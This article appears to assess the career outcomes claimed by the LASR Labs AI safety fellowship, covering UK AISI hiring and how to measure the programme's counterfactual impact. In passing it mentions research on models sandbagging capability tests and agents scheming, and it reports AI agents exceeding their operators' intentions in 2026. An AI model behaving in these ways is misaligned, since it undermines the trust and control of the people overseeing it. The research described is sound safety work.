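LASR Labs doesn't give the number of alumni, the date of the count or the share it heard from. Judging by cohort sizes, some of them guessed, roughly 60 to 80 people had finished the programme by the end of 2025. If the figure covers all of them, about 54 to 72 went on to work in the field.

The 90% figure is fairly new. In an October 2024 recruitment email, *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, Erin Robertson (2024) named OpenAI's evaluations team and UK AISI as destinations but gave no percentage. LASR Labs gave the 90% figure in the call that closed in March 2026, with a shorter list of employers that didn't include Geodesic Research or the EU AI Act office. By the time it repeated the figure for winter 2027, another 18 to 24 people had probably finished, and nearly all of them would have needed to find safety work within about five months to keep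 the share at 90%. They may have done so, or LASR Labs may not have recalculated the figure.

"Work in AI safety/security" is a broad category. Coefficient Giving makes grants and the EU AI Act office deals with regulation, so some alumni may not be doing technical research. Those jobs can be valuable, but 90% isn't a reliable estimate of an applicant's chance of joining a technical team.

It's also unclear how LASR Labs counts doctorates and short contracts. It says many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are researching AI safety in their PhD programmes, but doesn't say whether the 90% includes them. Some participants have already started a doctorate when they apply. If they return to it and work on safety, LASR Labs may have changed their topic but not their job. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, uses the stricter standard of a full-time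 career, so a three-month fellowship would count only if it led to something longer.

### From a project to a job

A supervisor watches participants work for 12 weeks and so learns far more about them than an employer would from an interview. The supervisor can then recommend them to colleagues or write a detailed reference. LASR Labs named three supervisors from UK AISI for winter 2027 applicants, each on a different team there: David Africa on alignment, Magda Dubois on the science of evaluations and Satvik Golechha on model transparency. Their participants could learn what each team needs before a vacancy comes up.

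The shared office probably helps participants more with other London employers than with UK AISI. Apollo Research is based at LISA, so participants can meet its staff over lunch or at a talk, but LASR Labs does not list UK AISI among the organisations there. Participants also leave with a paper, and some continue the project with the same supervisor, which gives them more to show an employer.

All of this is plausible, but LASR Labs hasn't published figures that would test it, such as how many alumni joined an organisation that employed their own supervisor. If many did, supervisors would look like an important part of the route; otherwise, the paper or the participants' earlier experience might matter more.

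### What UK AISI hires for

Among UK AISI's recent vacancies, a post on Golechha's team most closely matches LASR projects. In the advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed on 7 June 2026, the AI Security Institute asked for a track record of relevant work, such as papers, blog posts or other public contributions. Research scientists also needed hands-on experience with language models and good research taste, which LASR participants practise in week 0. Earlier training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", was helpful but not essential.

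The advertised projects included measuring how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and using sparse autoencoders or probes to detect faults that don't show in a model's behaviour. LASR teams have written papers on sparse autoencoders and probes, and probably one on written reasoning. UK AISI also wanted people who could supervise AI agents and check their work. LASR Labs' guidance on automating research might help participants with this.

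A LASR paper alone would probably not be enough to get a job at UK AISI. It was open to people with different amounts of experience, but expected to appoint at its level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000 and is one step above the lowest level it listed. Candidates could face six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview. UK AISI may hire people of any nationality, but it strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for counter-terrorist check security clearance, which could be an obstacle for some participants who came to London from abroad.

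There are also more junior jobs, such as the AI Security Institute's research assistant role, which closed to applications on 1 June. But vacancies don't always appear when a cohort finishes. On 12 October 2026, four days before the summer round ended, the institute's job board had eight listings. Four were invitations to express interest, three were for senior or lead roles, and the eighth was for a researcher or engineer on the Alignment Red Team. One day's listings are a poor guide to a year's hiring, but the timing of vacancies matters to participants whose stipends are about to end.

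UK AISI's place in government has also changed. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in July 2026 the government decided to divide that department's functions among others. Responsibility for UK AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government's July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. In September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back as UK AISI's chief technology officer at the end of the month.

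It isn't clear how these changes will affect recruitment. *AI safety*, a briefing for Parliament (Rough, 2026), describes government plans for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, after several agents went beyond what their operators intended in summer 2026. In October, UK AISI advertised technical roles in controlling such agents and investigating what they have done. The listing may be connected to those plans, and it suggests a growing need for people who have studied how agents misbehave.

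### Careers that can be traced

Felix Hofstätter's career is the clearest public example of what LASR Labs hopes to achieve. In 2023 he and Oliver Jaffe were on a five-person team under Francis Rhys Ward, which AI Safety Hub described as studying deception in language models. All three later worked on *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR paper about models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Hofstätter now works at Apollo Research and has returned to LASR Labs as a supervisor.

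LASR Labs can't take all the credit, because Hofstätter was also a MATS fellow. MATS lists the paper by van der Weij and colleagues as the work of two of its fellows, Hofstätter and Teun van der Weij. The 2023 project may have helped Hofstätter get into MATS, and MATS may have led to the job at Apollo. Apollo might also have hired Hofstätter without either programme. If both programmes count this career as a success, adding their alumni figures would count it twice.

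Jannes Elstner also went on to MATS after the summer 2025 round. Elstner had worked on the LASR study of when agents scheme, and at MATS helped develop a way to generate more realistic tests for scheming, with Victoria Krakovna as mentor. LASR Labs seems to have started a longer research interest in scheming. But Elstner's next step was another training programme, and LASR Labs hasn't explained whether it counts that as working in AI safety.

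Participants' moves to UK AISI are harder to follow, because LASR Labs doesn't name the alumni who work there. The nearest case is Golechha, who joined the *A is for Absorption* paper after the 2024 round and was independent at the time. Golechha's later move to UK AISI shows that the two groups overlap, but there is no sign that Golechha took part in the programme, so this isn't an example of a participant finding a job there.

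Other people at UK AISI had much more research experience than a 13-week programme can give. MATS's profile of Asa Cooper Stickland, a research scientist at UK AISI, lists a doctorate from Edinburgh, a postdoc at New York University and a MATS fellowship. Cooper Stickland would have been a strong candidate for many research jobs even without the fellowship.

These people are not a random sample of LASR Labs alumni or of UK AISI's staff. Researchers who stay in the field appear on papers and lists of supervisors, so they are much easier to find than somebody who finished the programme and went back to software engineering.

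### What participants and supervisors have written

There are few public accounts of what the programme was like. Most of the available comments from participants are short quotations in LASR Labs' autumn 2024 call, and they praise the supervisors and the experience of working in a team. LASR Labs chose these quotations to attract applicants, so they show that some people found the programme useful but not how many.

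There don't seem to be any retrospectives by supervisors or critical accounts by former participants. The programme probably has around 100 alumni by now, and some of them were probably on teams that got on badly or had projects that failed. But most people never write about a course they have taken. Alumni may also be reluctant to criticise this one in public, because the field is small and they may want jobs or grants from people connected to the programme. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded LASR Labs and employed its alumni.

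The organisers have published little about what went wrong either. AI Safety Hub's review of the 2023 round mostly covered the papers and their limitations, and did not include survey results or describe problems with the programme itself.

### How much would have happened anyway?

LASR Labs' counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the programme. Even a complete and accurate figure for alumni careers would not measure that difference.

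Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 alumni, 70 reply to a survey, and 63 of those work in AI safety. The organisers could correctly report that 90% of respondents work in the field, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 63%, if none of the other 30 do, to 93%, if all of them do. It is probably below 90%, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply.

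Suppose 60% of the alumni would have ended up in AI safety anyway. If 90% actually did, the programme's effect is 30 percentage points. A different assumption about either number would change this estimate a great deal.

| True share working in safety | Effect if 30% would have got there anyway | Effect if 60% would have got there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 60 points | 30 points |
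| 93% | 63 points | 33 points |

A high share of participants would probably have got there anyway, because LASR Labs selects people with relevant skills who already want a job in the field. For example, Andrzej Szablewski, a recent computer science graduate from Cambridge, presented research in December 2025 and joined the winter 2026 cohort the following month. Somebody in that position has other ways into the field. Pivotal's advertisement for its seventh cohort, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, also lists UK AISI among its alumni's employers, along with Google DeepMind.

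But the other fellowships turn away most of their applicants, so even a good candidate could easily have been rejected. LASR Labs may have made a bigger difference to the chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety, since they had less to show another employer. It might also have helped people who would have entered the field eventually to start a year earlier or get a better job. A participant who discovers that research doesn't suit them has also learned something useful, though such cases would lower the 90%.

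The benefit to AI safety as a whole could be smaller than the benefit to participants. If UK AISI hires a LASR alumnus for a job that someone else would have done almost as well, the field gains only the difference in their performance. It gains more if the job would have stayed empty, or if the other candidate finds equally useful work elsewhere.

### What other programmes have measured

MATS published much more about its summer 2023 programme, which had 60 participants. It asked them what they would otherwise have done that summer, and let them choose more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% that they might have studied on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company. Thirteen thought they would probably have done research with a mentor anyway. One of them expected they would have had the same mentor, but remotely and in "a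 much worse environment". Many participants were evidently already trying to get into research, so MATS may mainly have improved how they did it.

MATS also asked participants to compare the value of the programme with what they would otherwise have done that summer. Only 17 answered. Nine thought they would have spent the summer somewhat less usefully, and eight much less usefully. People who enjoyed the programme were probably more likely to answer, and they were guessing how useful the alternative would have been.

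MATS found that 75% of its participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the programme. This supports LASR Labs' emphasis on papers. Requiring everyone to submit a paper addresses the obstacle directly, although an employer may care more about the paper's quality than its existence.

MATS thought it was too early to judge participants' careers and planned to look at them 6 to 12 months after the programme. LASR Labs has a figure for careers but, unlike MATS, no survey of what participants would otherwise have done.

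The 2023 fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, is closer to LASR Labs in size. Nora and Dusan ran it for 18 fellows and 11 mentors and reviewed it in *Retrospective*. They quoted anonymous comments from both groups and listed the research projects, including one for which the fellow submitted no written work. They believed that the programme had caused more people to move into AI risk research than in 2022, but gave no rate. The fellows also had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows, so better results could have come from selecting more experienced people. LASR Labs would face the same problem if it compared its recent cohorts with its 2023 cohort.

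| Evidence | LASR Labs, 2026 calls | MATS, summer 2023 | PIBBSS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Not given | 60 | 18 |
| Careers afterwards | 90% in safety or security | Too early to assess | Examples, but no rate |
| Participants' views | None in survey form | Survey scores and comments | Selected survey comments |
| Supervisors' or mentors' views | None | Ratings of participants | Selected survey comments |
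| What would have happened otherwise | Nothing published | Participants' own estimates | Organisers' judgement |

All three programmes reported on themselves, and none of them compared its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. LASR Labs could make this comparison by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, since it already assesses and interviews candidates. One round would be too small for a precise estimate. If 90% of 20 participants and 60% of 20 near misses went into safety work, the margin of error on the 30-point difference would be about 25 points either way. Combining four rounds would reduce the margin to about 13 points.

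Some of the applicants who narrowly missed a place would join MATS or Pivotal instead, which would make LASR Labs' effect look smaller. That would make the comparison more useful to a funder, because it would show what LASR Labs adds to existing programmes.
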